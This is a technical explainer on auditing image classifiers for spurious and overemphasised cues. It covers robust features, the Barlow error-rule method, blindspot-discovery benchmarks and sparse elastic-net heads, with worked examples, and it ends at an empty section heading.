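# Robust features as tools for finding spurious correlations in vision models

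## Spurious cues, adversarial training and readable features

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from examples whose labels name the object but do not show where it is in the picture. If a background, a tool or a hand appears with the object often enough, the classifier can use it as evidence for the class, and researchers call it a spurious feature. One family of methods looks for spurious features inside adversarially trained models, whose training includes images with small, worst-case changes. These methods depend on the fact that people can interpret the internal features of such models more easily than those of ordinary ones.

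*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses the class "otter" as an example. In ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many otters appear in or beside water. A classifier that associates water with the label can do well on these photographs but worse on the rarer ones of otters on land. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem, because many otters in the usual test photographs are also in or beside water.

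*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. For "otter", fur is core and water is spurious. Fingers are spurious for "band aid", and food is spurious for "plate". For an audit, the classifier must also use the spurious feature as evidence. Water in otter photographs is a property of the dataset, and it becomes a fault in a classifier only if the classifier's score for "otter" depends on it.

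Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the class. Neuron 595 in Wang and colleagues' model responds to flowers, which are a core feature for "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly". An auditor therefore has to judge class-feature pairs, and a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million of them.

The two definitions don't settle some cases. Only some purses have a buckle, so a buckle is neither always part of the object nor separate from it. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, found a classifier that did worse on purses without a buckle, and they put such cases under a separate heading, "overemphasized features".

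### Neural features and the linear head

Most image classifiers divide naturally at the last layer. Everything before it turns an image $x$ into a vector $R(x)$ of $k$ numbers, the activations of the penultimate layer. Each of these numbers is a neural feature. In ResNet-50, a widely used network that supplies the features in both Singla papers, $k$ is 2,048. The last layer, the linear head, then computes a raw score for every class $c$, called the logit:

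$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{cj}\,R_j(x)$$

Here $w_{cj}$ is the weight that connects neural feature $j$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

Since the head only multiplies and adds, the contribution of a neural feature to a class is exactly $w_{cj}R_j(x)$, and anyone with the model's weights can compute it. Suppose a flower neuron has activation 2 on some photograph and weight 0.5 for "monarch butterfly". It then adds 1 to the butterfly's logit. But the weights don't show that the neuron responds to flowers, so a person has to look at what activates it to find out.

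A feature in an ordinary network may not correspond to anything a person could name. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its feature vector $R$ nearly matched that of the second. The altered photograph still looked like the first one. Two pictures that nobody would confuse can therefore have nearly identical features, so the features cannot simply list what a person sees in them.

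### Adversarial training

Predictions show the same oversensitivity. A change too faint to notice can move a standard model's prediction to a wrong class, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The most successful defence so far has been to put such images into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

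Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In both formulas, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that distribution. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The new symbol $\delta$ is a change to the image, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This length is at most $\varepsilon$, so the altered image stays within a ball around the original, called the L2 ball. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging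 change in the ball. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make that loss as small as possible on average.

In practice, for each batch of images, the training program takes several gradient steps that change the images to raise the loss, and it pulls the change back into the ball whenever it strays outside (projected gradient descent). Then it updates the weights on the altered images. This takes longer than ordinary training and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed this drop in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* when they trained on full datasets. This drop in accuracy is one reason the model that needs an audit is usually a standard one, while the readable features come from another model.

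Both Singla papers used a robust ResNet-50 with a radius of 3. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly moves every value by about 0.008, or two of the usual 256 brightness levels. The same change concentrated on a few pixels can turn only three of them from black to white. Changes this small cannot add or remove a lake, so adversarial training does not train a model to ignore the water around an otter, and a robust model may itself rely on spurious cues. This is useful to an auditor, because a model that ignored water could not provide a feature for detecting it.

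### Why people can read robust features

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task to isolate what adversarial training changes. The label is +1 or −1, and one input agrees with it 95% of the time. Many other inputs are random noise with a mean shifted slightly towards the correct label, so each is nearly useless alone. With 10,000 such inputs, a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the average over the single input that is right 95% of the time.

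Now suppose an adversary can shift every weak input by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The shift is small compared with the noise, which has size 1, but it moves each input's mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The accuracy of a classifier that averages these inputs falls below 1%. The dependable input hardly changes, since its values are +1 and −1. A classifier trained against such shifts relies on that input and is 95% accurate with or without the adversary. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable in this task. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, for example, has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

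Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain masses of faint, useful evidence of this sort. They count any function $f$ from images to numbers as a feature. If each image $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, $f$ is useful when the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive, and robust when the average stays positive after an adversary has changed every image in the most harmful permitted way. To test whether useful but non-robust features matter, they gave each training image a wrong class according to a fixed rule and altered the image imperceptibly until a standard model put it in that class. Then they trained a new classifier on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, every image in this training set looked mislabelled. The new classifier must nevertheless have learned useful patterns that people cannot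 see, because it correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) qualifies the theory by pointing out that some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data and are instead blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. The objection limits their account as a general theory of adversarial examples, but a standard model can still gain real accuracy from patterns people can't see, which is the part of the account that auditors need.

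The consequences appear when someone tries to visualize what a neuron responds to. The usual procedure starts from a photograph, a plain grey image or noise, and goes as follows.

1. A program computes the gradient of the neuron's activation $R_j$ with respect to the pixels. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the activation fastest.
2. The program moves the image a small step in that direction and computes the gradient again, often hundreds of times.
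3. In a standard model the steepest direction is usually a faint, brittle pattern, since such patterns raise the activation a great deal for very little change in the pixels. The activation climbs, and the picture still looks like its starting point with some noise on top.
4. In a robust model, training has penalised responses that a small change could exploit, so the faint patterns have lost most of their effect. The directions that remain are patterns that stay informative under attack, such as stripes or petals, and these take large changes to the pixels.
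5. The climb therefore has to draw the stripes or petals into the picture, where a person can recognise them.

Engstrom and colleagues ran this procedure on robust and standard ResNet-50 models and found the predicted contrast. In the robust model, a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting images. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most, so it was not an artefact of the procedure. When they repeated the matching experiment with the two photographs, the robust model's features for the first came close to those for the second only after a change far larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training.

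That last result is an experimental finding that the training objective doesn't guarantee. The objective constrains the loss rather than individual neurons, and only within $\varepsilon$ of the training images, whereas the visualisation goes far outside that range. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior, meaning a built-in preference for features that are insensitive to the same small changes as human vision.

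An older way to get presentable pictures from a standard model is to constrain the procedure that generates them, for instance by randomly jittering the image between steps or by smoothing it. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to separate the model's contribution from the constraint's, and that the constraint may suppress features the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more broadly that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An auditor who uses readable robust features to describe a standard model can therefore describe only part of what it does.

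### Later support and its limits

The contrast between robust and standard models first drew attention in gradient maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Tsipras and colleagues saw incoherent noise in the maps of standard models and recognisable edges in those of robust ones. The noise is less surprising given a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret. They showed that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, which means that ordinary training leaves the gradients largely undetermined. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) takes this result as a starting point.

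In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) justified this connection theoretically for linear classifiers. The geometry makes it plausible. If the decision boundary is $w\cdot x=0$, the distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is the length of $x$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. For an image of given length, a larger distance means that the gradient $w$ points more nearly along the image, and so looks more like it. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two overlapping Gaussian clouds. In the worst case, the gradient of the robust classifier lies closer to the line between the two class centres.

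Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. They showed that, in the limit of abundant data and weak attacks, this training selects one of the most accurate classifiers by balancing low complexity against small average gradients. For L-infinity attacks, which cap the change to each pixel separately, gradient size is the sum of absolute values. This favours gradients with most entries at zero, and therefore clean, sparse saliency maps. Their measurements on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are consistent with this. For L2 attacks, gradient size is the ordinary Euclidean length, which favours short gradients but not sparse ones, and in their experiments L2 training did not increase sparsity. Barlow, the method of Singla, Nushi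 and colleagues, and Salient ImageNet both use L2 models, so this kind of sparsity does not explain why their features are readable.

More robustness does not always help either. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of CIFAR-10 models with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the data distribution, their stand-in for what people perceive. The agreement rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. An auditor can therefore choose a radius for the perturbation ball that is too small or too large.

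Work from 2026 still treats the basic effect as established. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies how attackers reconstruct private images from a model, reports that greater robustness generally goes with more recognisable structure in the gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet models to steer changes to images along meaningful directions. However, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) confirm that adversarial training tends to produce sparser maps that are steadier under changes to the input, but find that the maps can shift noticeably under changes that don't affect the prediction. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which tests 18 networks of varying robustness, concludes that even the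 highly robust ones remain "exponentially misaligned" with human perception. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that robust models are more readable than standard ones, and it supports this for images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that in other kinds of data robust features need not match patterns that people can perceive.

### Three views of a neural feature

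Auditors normally use three kinds of picture to name what a neuron responds to. Singla, Nushi and colleagues put this combination together, and Singla and Feizi adopted it.

The simplest way to visualize a neuron's feature is to show the five or six photographs that activate the neuron most. The auditor looks for what the photographs have in common, but they often share several things. In one example from Singla, Nushi and colleagues, every photograph showed sky, water and ground, and any of these could have been the cue.

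A heatmap narrows this down by location. In ResNet-50, each neural feature is the average of a coarse grid of values laid over the image. The heatmap is this grid before averaging, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and stretched to the size of the photograph. In the landscape example, the bright region lay on the ground. But the grid is only seven cells by seven for an image of the usual size, so a heatmap cannot separate things that touch or overlap. In a set of monkey photographs, the heatmap highlighted the body in one, the tail in another and the face in a third.

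The feature attack addresses such cases. It applies the climbing procedure described above to the activating photographs themselves, so that the cue grows stronger in place. For the monkeys, it amplified limbs and a tail against green, and Singla, Nushi and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to these and not to the face. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the attack enhanced the wires. The feature is therefore not core for the class "cougar", as it would have been if it responded to the animal. Barlow allows a change of length 500, compared with 3 in training, so the result exaggerates the cue and is no longer a natural photograph. The method works only if the model is robust enough for the exaggerated cue to be recognizable.

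Singla, Nushi and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,200 visualisations and collected 5,971 answers about which view had helped them most. The heatmap alone got 43% of the answers, the feature attack alone 18%, and both together 32%; the remaining 7% chose neither. These answers measure only how helpful workers found each view, because the study had no answer key to check whether they had named the cue correctly. All the visualisations came from a robust model, so the survey did not compare robust features with standard ones. The researchers compared the two by eye for five classes and judged the robust features much more interpretable, but they left a comparison using human subjects to others.

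### Four questions for an audit

A readable picture of a neuron is a tool for auditing a model. Before we can call an audit reliable, we have to answer four questions about it.

1. Can people name the cue? Robust features improve the odds without guaranteeing success. Crowd workers who looked at one feature for "great white shark" offered "high contrast lines", "Psychedelic colors" and "triangle", from which no engineer could plan a repair.

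2. Does the audited model use the cue? When the features come from a separate robust model, Singla, Nushi and colleagues caution, they are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of what the audited model computes. Evidence has to come from the audited model itself, for example from how its predictions change when the cue is absent or damaged.

3. Which cues does the audit miss? Singla and Feizi expect trouble with cues that have no location, such as a person's gender or race. They also point out that a search which starts from a model's errors will overlook a spurious cue that always leads to the right answer. The brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated fall outside any vocabulary of robust features.

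4. Which cues does the audit report wrongly? A neuron may respond to two things at once while the annotator names only one. The annotator may also misjudge what belongs to the object, or the robust model may rely on a cue that the audited model ignores. Any of these errors can send a team off to collect new photographs for a fault that its classifier does not have.

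## Barlow: explaining a classifier's errors with another model's features

Barlow is a method for finding the conditions under which an image classifier makes mistakes and describing them with the neural features of a separate robust model. Singla and colleagues released it in 2020 and presented it at CVPR in 2021. Earlier methods mostly relied on crowd workers to label visual attributes in the photographs, which is expensive for a large dataset and works only if someone guesses in advance which attributes matter. Barlow replaces these labels with the neurons of a robust ResNet-50. It needs only predictions from the audited model, so an engineer can apply it to any classifier without looking at its weights.

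### From misclassified images to a rule

The procedure has five steps.

1. The robust model turns every image into 2,048 neural features.
2. The engineer chooses a class, for example "purse", and collects images in one of two ways. Grouping by label collects every image with the label "purse", and the failures are the purses that the audited model missed. Grouping by prediction collects every image that the audited model classified as "purse", and the failures are the images with some other label.
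3. The program marks each image as a failure ($F=1$) or a success ($F=0$) of the audited model. It then keeps the 20 features that have the highest mutual information with $F$.
4. The program fits a shallow decision tree that predicts $F$ from these 20 features. Each split compares one feature with a threshold. A tree of depth 1 has one split and two end points, or leaves, while a tree of depth 3 has up to eight leaves, with at most three conditions leading to each.
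5. The engineer picks a leaf with many errors and reads its conditions as a failure rule, such as "the model often fails when feature $j$ is below $t$". To find out what feature $j$ responds to, the engineer looks at activating images, heatmaps and feature attacks.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about failure:

$$I(R_j;F)=H(F)-H(F\mid R_j)$$

The entropy $H(F)$ measures this uncertainty in bits. If a share $p$ of the images are failures, it equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 when half the images are failures and 0 when none are. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the feature's value is known.

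Most classifiers are right more often than wrong, so a tree could get a low error by predicting success for every image. The version of Barlow in Domino, a software library for finding groups of errors, prevents this by giving each failure extra weight, so that failures and successes count equally in total. The library keeps 128 features by default instead of 20, so its results can differ from the published ones.

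### The purse example

Suppose a group of $N$ images contains $M$ failures, and leaf $\ell$ of the tree receives $n_\ell$ images with $m_\ell$ failures. The base error rate of the group is $M/N$. Each leaf has an error rate (ER), the share of its images that are failures, and an error coverage (EC), the share of all failures that fall in it:

$$\mathrm{ER}_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{n_\ell},\qquad \mathrm{EC}_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{M}$$

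A useful rule needs both to be high. A leaf with three images, all misclassified, has an error rate of 1 and explains almost nothing. A leaf with every image in the group covers all the failures but has only the base error rate. The average leaf error rate (ALER) combines the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{ALER}=\sum_\ell \mathrm{EC}_\ell\,\mathrm{ER}_\ell$$

If we pick a failure at random and look up the error rate of its leaf, this is the value we should expect.

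For "purse", Singla and colleagues found a feature that responds to a buckle. The standard classifier had a base error rate of 0.3085. In the leaf where the buckle feature was weak, the error rate was 0.4179, and that leaf contained 0.6409 of the failures. The counts below are calculated from these rates and assume the class has 1,300 photographs, about the usual number in ImageNet's training set.

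| Purse photographs | Images | Failures | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature weak | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
| Buckle feature strong | 685 | 144 | 0.2102 | 0.3591 |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 |

The average leaf error rate is therefore

$$0.6409\times0.4179+0.3591\times0.2102=0.3433,$$

which is 0.0348 above the base error rate. Singla and colleagues use this difference to judge how important a class's failure pattern is.

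The rule describes a real difference, since the classifier fails twice as often on purses without a visible buckle as on the others, but it is far from a full account of the errors. The classifier still gets 58% of the purses without a visible buckle right, and more than a third of its failures are on purses with one. Knowing which leaf a photograph falls in reduces the uncertainty about failure, initially 0.891 bits, by about 0.037 bits, or 4%.

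The average leaf error rate can't be lower than the base error rate, and the two are equal only if all leaves have the same error rate. Even a split on pure noise will therefore usually raise the average a little on the images used to fit the tree, and Domino's version of Barlow computes the leaf error rates on those same images. This hardly matters for the purse, because with the counts above, the gap between 0.42 and 0.21 is about eight standard errors, too large to be an accident of searching through 2,048 features. But a deep tree can have leaves with only a dozen images, and an engineer should recompute the error rates of such leaves on new images before trusting them.

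### Spurious and overemphasised cues

Barlow's rules have the same form whether the cue is spurious or not. The tree contains only feature numbers and thresholds, so a person has to decide what kind of failure each rule describes. The cue may be spurious, like the water around an otter, or overemphasised, like the buckle on a purse.

The two cases need different fixes. The otter classifier should stop using water as evidence. The purse classifier can keep using buckles, because a buckle is fair evidence of a purse, but it needs more training examples of purses without buckles.

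The class "hog" had the largest difference between average leaf error rate and base error rate, and its errors were concentrated on animals that were not pinkish. Colour is a property of the animal, so this too looks like overemphasis. For "tiger cat", the class with the largest increase in error rate, the errors were concentrated on photographs that were not close-ups of the face. That condition concerns how the photographer framed the animal, and it fits neither heading well.

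Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, looked for both rules with a different method. They plotted all training images of a class on a two-dimensional map of a standard classifier's own features and coloured each point by the classifier's confidence. The map for "hog" showed lower confidence for brown hogs than for pink ones, as expected. The map for "tiger cat" didn't show the expected pattern, and the low-confidence region they found contained grey tiger cats indoors instead. A two-dimensional map loses information, so this doesn't refute the tiger cat rule, but the independent check confirmed only one of two of Barlow's most striking results.

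### Do robust features explain a standard model?

Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to a standard model and a robust one, using robust features for both. They then counted the classes whose tree had at least one valid leaf, meaning a leaf that met their criteria for a failure rule. With images grouped by label and trees of depth 1, the share of such classes was 0.596 for the standard model and 0.977 for the robust model.

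The obvious explanation is that a robust model computes its class scores from robust features, so a weak feature directly lowers the score and causes errors. A standard model uses its own features, some of which respond to patterns that people can't see. For about 40% of classes, no single robust feature separated the standard model's failures well enough. If this explanation is right, the figures measure how much an engineer loses by explaining one model with another's features.

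A second possible explanation is that robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, which gives the tree more failures to learn from within a class. This may account for some of the gap.

The gap also disappears in deeper trees. At depth 3 the shares were 0.900 for the standard model and 0.899 for the robust one. So a combination of robust features can describe a standard model's failures in most classes, even where one feature can't. But a rule that combines features is harder to read. If an engineer names each feature correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will name all the features in a three-feature rule correctly only about half the time.

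The purse example is more encouraging. Barlow's rule concerned the buckle for the standard model and strings for the robust model. Barlow describes both models with robust features, so the two rules should have agreed if they reflected only the dataset. The rule evidently depends on which images the audited model gets wrong, so it gives some information about that model, though it doesn't establish that the standard model has a buckle detector.

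Every tree used robust features, so these figures show how well those features explain the errors of two models. They don't show whether robust features explain errors better than standard ones. Testing that would require building trees from both kinds of feature and seeing which rules people interpret correctly.

### A test with known failures

Finding groups of images with high error rates is a weak test of a method like Barlow. Plumb and colleagues point out that a random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but no common theme. They define a blindspot as a group of images that share a description and on which the model does much worse than on the rest. To measure whether a method finds the right groups, they built classifiers whose blindspots they already knew.

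Their synthetic pictures contain squares, rectangles, circles and text in different colours and textures, and the classifier has to detect whether there is a square. In the training data, they mislabelled all pictures with a particular combination of five to seven attributes, such as a blue striped square and text on a noisy background. The classifier learned to fail on these pictures, its blindspots, and was nearly perfect on the rest. Each method could then return ten groups of images. A method found a blindspot if its groups together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's images, counting only groups in which at least 80% of the images came from that blindspot. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots that a method found.

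Plumb and colleagues compared Barlow with three methods that cluster images instead of fitting a tree. Spotlight and their own PlaneSpot use the audited model's features. The Domino method, which shares its name with the library, uses features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on two collections of real photographs, COCO and OpenImages, with more lenient thresholds.

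| Method | Source of features | Synthetic pictures | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Robust model | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | Audited model | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | Audited model | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Barlow came last in all three tests, but on the synthetic pictures, in the cases where it found anything, only 3% of its groups matched no real blindspot. It usually failed by returning groups that contained too many images from outside any blindspot.

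Tree depth explains part of this. When Plumb and colleagues tuned Barlow on separate synthetic examples, trees of depth 3 found 7% of the blindspots and trees of depth 11 found 48%, so they used depth 11 for the comparison. A rule with three conditions cannot isolate a blindspot defined by five attributes, unless one neuron happens to respond to several of them. A rule with eleven conditions might isolate it, but would be too complicated to read easily, and readability is the reason to use robust features.

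Plumb and colleagues blame the decision tree, which can split on only one feature at a time. They can't rule out that the robust features also contributed, because they never ran Barlow with other features or another method with robust ones. They found that the two methods with outside features, Barlow and Domino, were more sensitive to which attributes defined the blindspot. When they gave Domino the audited model's own features, its discovery rate on the synthetic pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.80. On COCO, however, Domino with CLIP features did much better than Spotlight with the audited model's features. Outside features can therefore help or hurt, depending on how well they suit the images.

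The test also differs from an ordinary audit because its blindspots came from mislabelled training images, and natural blindspots may behave differently. Another difference is that the discovery rate measures whether a method returns the right images, whereas Singla and colleagues designed Barlow to help a person name a cause.

Later work on finding groups of errors has mostly used CLIP. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) takes its image features from CLIP, following earlier work. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method quantitatively with four others, but not with Barlow.

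### The two user studies

Singla and colleagues tested Barlow with people in two studies. In the first, the survey about heatmaps and feature attacks, 312 crowd workers judged the 1,200 visualisations, with about 19 answers per worker and five per visualisation. In the second, 14 practitioners worked with the failure explanations, and Singla and colleagues concluded that such explanations can help engineers with error analysis and debugging.

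Neither study had a control arm with standard features, so we can't tell how much the robust model contributed when workers found a visualisation helpful or practitioners found a rule useful. Photographs and heatmaps from a standard model might have produced some of the same answers. The researchers' own comparison by eye can't resolve this, because they designed the method.

A control would not be hard to add. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a human evaluation of similar methods, included a baseline that drew random groups from the misclassified images. Any value that participants found in those groups could not have come from a grouping algorithm. The equivalent for Barlow would be a second set of rules, built from a standard model's features and presented in the same format.

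Such a study also needs a way to check whether the participants are right. Plumb and colleagues suggest asking people to write down what kind of image they think the model fails on. The researchers would then gather new images that match this description, without knowing how the model performs on them, and measure its accuracy. Unlike asking people whether an explanation was helpful, this would test whether they had named a feature correctly.

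### Cues that cause no errors

Barlow starts from a classifier's failures, so it can miss a spurious cue that leads the model to the right answer. Singla and Feizi raised this objection, which follows from the formula for mutual information. For example, a classifier might correctly label 1,000 photographs of otters in water by relying on the water alone. There are no failures, so $H(F)$ is 0. Mutual information can't exceed $H(F)$, so it is 0 for every feature, including the water feature, and Barlow can't detect the classifier's reliance on water.

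A few random errors don't make a feature informative about failure. If the classifier misses 50 otters because the photographs are blurred, and water is as prominent in those photographs as in the rest, the water feature still doesn't help predict which otters the classifier will miss.

If 50 of the 1,000 photographs instead show otters on land, and the classifier misses 40 of these and no others, a split on the water feature gives a leaf with an error rate of 0.8 that covers all the failures, so Barlow finds the problem. The objection therefore applies when the dataset has no images of the class without the cue. Grouping by prediction can catch some of these cases, because a photograph of an empty lake classified as "otter" then counts as a failure. This works only if the dataset contains such photographs and the classifier gets them wrong.

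The same problem limits Barlow's use on very accurate models. A class with 1,300 training images and an error rate of 1% has only 13 failures, too few to choose 20 of 2,048 features reliably. Singla and Feizi therefore consider Barlow suited to models with low training accuracy. Their own method selects features by how much each contributes to the class score, without using failures.

### Correlation with failure

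Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. The purse rule shows that errors are more common when the buckle feature is weak, but not that the missing buckle causes them. Purses without a buckle may differ from the others in many other ways. For example, more of them may be soft cloth pouches, and the classifier may have trouble with the shape or the material.

Other methods face the same difficulty, and two cases that Plumb and colleagues examined show how it can mislead. An earlier method had indicated that a classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, by the hands holding it. If so, the classifier should do worse on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues collected new photographs from the web, 40 each of tench held by people, in nets and under water. The classifier was right on all 40 of the fish held by people and 39 of those in nets, but only 35 of those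 under water. The samples are small, but they suggest that the classifier does worse on underwater photographs, rather than on photographs without hands in general.

In the second case, a classifier did worse on cups in photographs without a dining table. This looks like a spurious dependence on tables, but the cause may be the size of the cups, which tend to take up more of the picture when there is a table than when the photograph shows, say, a sports stadium. If the classifier fails on cups that are only a few pixels wide, training it to disregard tables would not help.

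An engineer could check the purse rule in two ways before acting on it. Testing the classifier on new photographs of purses without a buckle would show whether the higher error rate holds outside the original data. To find out whether the buckle itself matters, the engineer would have to cover or remove it in photographs of purses that have one, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

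## Sparse linear heads: reducing a decision to a few features

Barlow's rules show only a correlation between features and errors. The weights of the linear head are more direct evidence of what a classifier uses, but a ResNet-50's head has about two million of them, too many for an auditor to examine. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps a trained network's features fixed and replaces its head with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 needs only about 20 features per class to stay close to its original accuracy.

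### The elastic net

Wong and colleagues first rescale each neural feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that weights on different features are comparable. They then fit the head with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. For a classifier, its objective is

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(W R(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_{c,j}|w_{cj}|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,j}w_{cj}^2\Big)$$

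The first term is the average loss over the $N$ training images. Here $W$ contains the weights $w_{cj}$, and $b$ contains the constants. The second term penalises large weights. The parameter $\lambda$ sets its overall strength, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, divides it between a penalty on the weights' absolute values (L1) and a penalty on their squares (L2).

The L1 penalty makes some weights exactly zero. It rises at the same rate, $\lambda\alpha$, however small a weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the loss faster than that. The L2 penalty flattens out near zero, so on its own it shrinks weights without eliminating them. The program first takes a step that lowers the loss. It then moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero if the weight would cross it, and divides the result by a number slightly above 1. With a distance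 of 0.05, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.35 before the division, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.

The L2 penalty matters when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose two neurons respond identically to water, and the class "otter" needs a total weight of 1 on water. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half, because the absolute values add up to 1 either way. Half the sum of squares is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the L2 penalty is lower when the neurons share the weight. Closely correlated features therefore tend to enter the head together, and an auditor is less likely to overlook one of the two water neurons. In their timing experiments, Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which keeps the L2 penalty small but large enough to break such ties.

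Wong and colleagues fit a series of heads with different values of $\lambda$, so they don't have to choose one in advance. The program starts at a value so high that every weight is zero and lowers it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that, fitting a head each time. This series of heads is called the regularisation path. Features enter it one after another as the penalty weakens, and the earliest ones seemed, by eye, more closely related to the object. For most of their experiments, they picked the sparsest head whose accuracy on held-out images was at most 5% below the best.

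Existing software couldn't compute such a path for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Their solver, glm-saga, processes the images in batches on a graphics card. The gradient from a single batch is noisy, so the solver corrects it with stored gradient information for each training image. Storing the full gradient for the ImageNet head would take about two million numbers per image. But in a linear head, this gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the prediction errors, so the solver needs to store only 1,000 errors per image.

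With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, glm-saga took 33 minutes to compute a path, while glmnet, a widely used package, took 776. The difference is partly because glmnet ran on an ordinary processor, and with only 1,000 images glmnet was faster. glm-saga computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours. An engineer can therefore see how much accuracy is lost at each degree of sparsity before choosing a head.

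### A dense and a sparse head on one photograph

An invented example shows how the two heads differ for an auditor. The photograph is of an otter in water, and the closest competing class is "beaver", with a logit of 1.5 under both heads. The activations below are in standard deviations above the average, and the constants are zero.

| Neural feature | Activation | Dense weight | Dense contribution | Sparse weight | Sparse contribution |
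|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Water | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 others | 1.0 each | 0.05 each | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit for "otter" | | | 2.2 | | 2.2 |

Both heads predict "otter" with the same score. In the dense head, fur and water contribute only 1.2, less than the 1.5 for "beaver", so an auditor can't explain the decision from these two features alone. In the sparse head, the same two features fully explain the decision.

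The two heads also depend on water to different degrees. If the water feature were at its average activation, the dense head would still predict "otter", with a logit of 1.6, but the sparse head's logit would fall to 1.2 and it would predict "beaver". A correct description of the sparse head can therefore be wrong about the dense head. An engineer who deploys the sparse head can act on the audit directly, while one who keeps the dense head has to retest each suspected cue on it.

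### What the ten heaviest features capture

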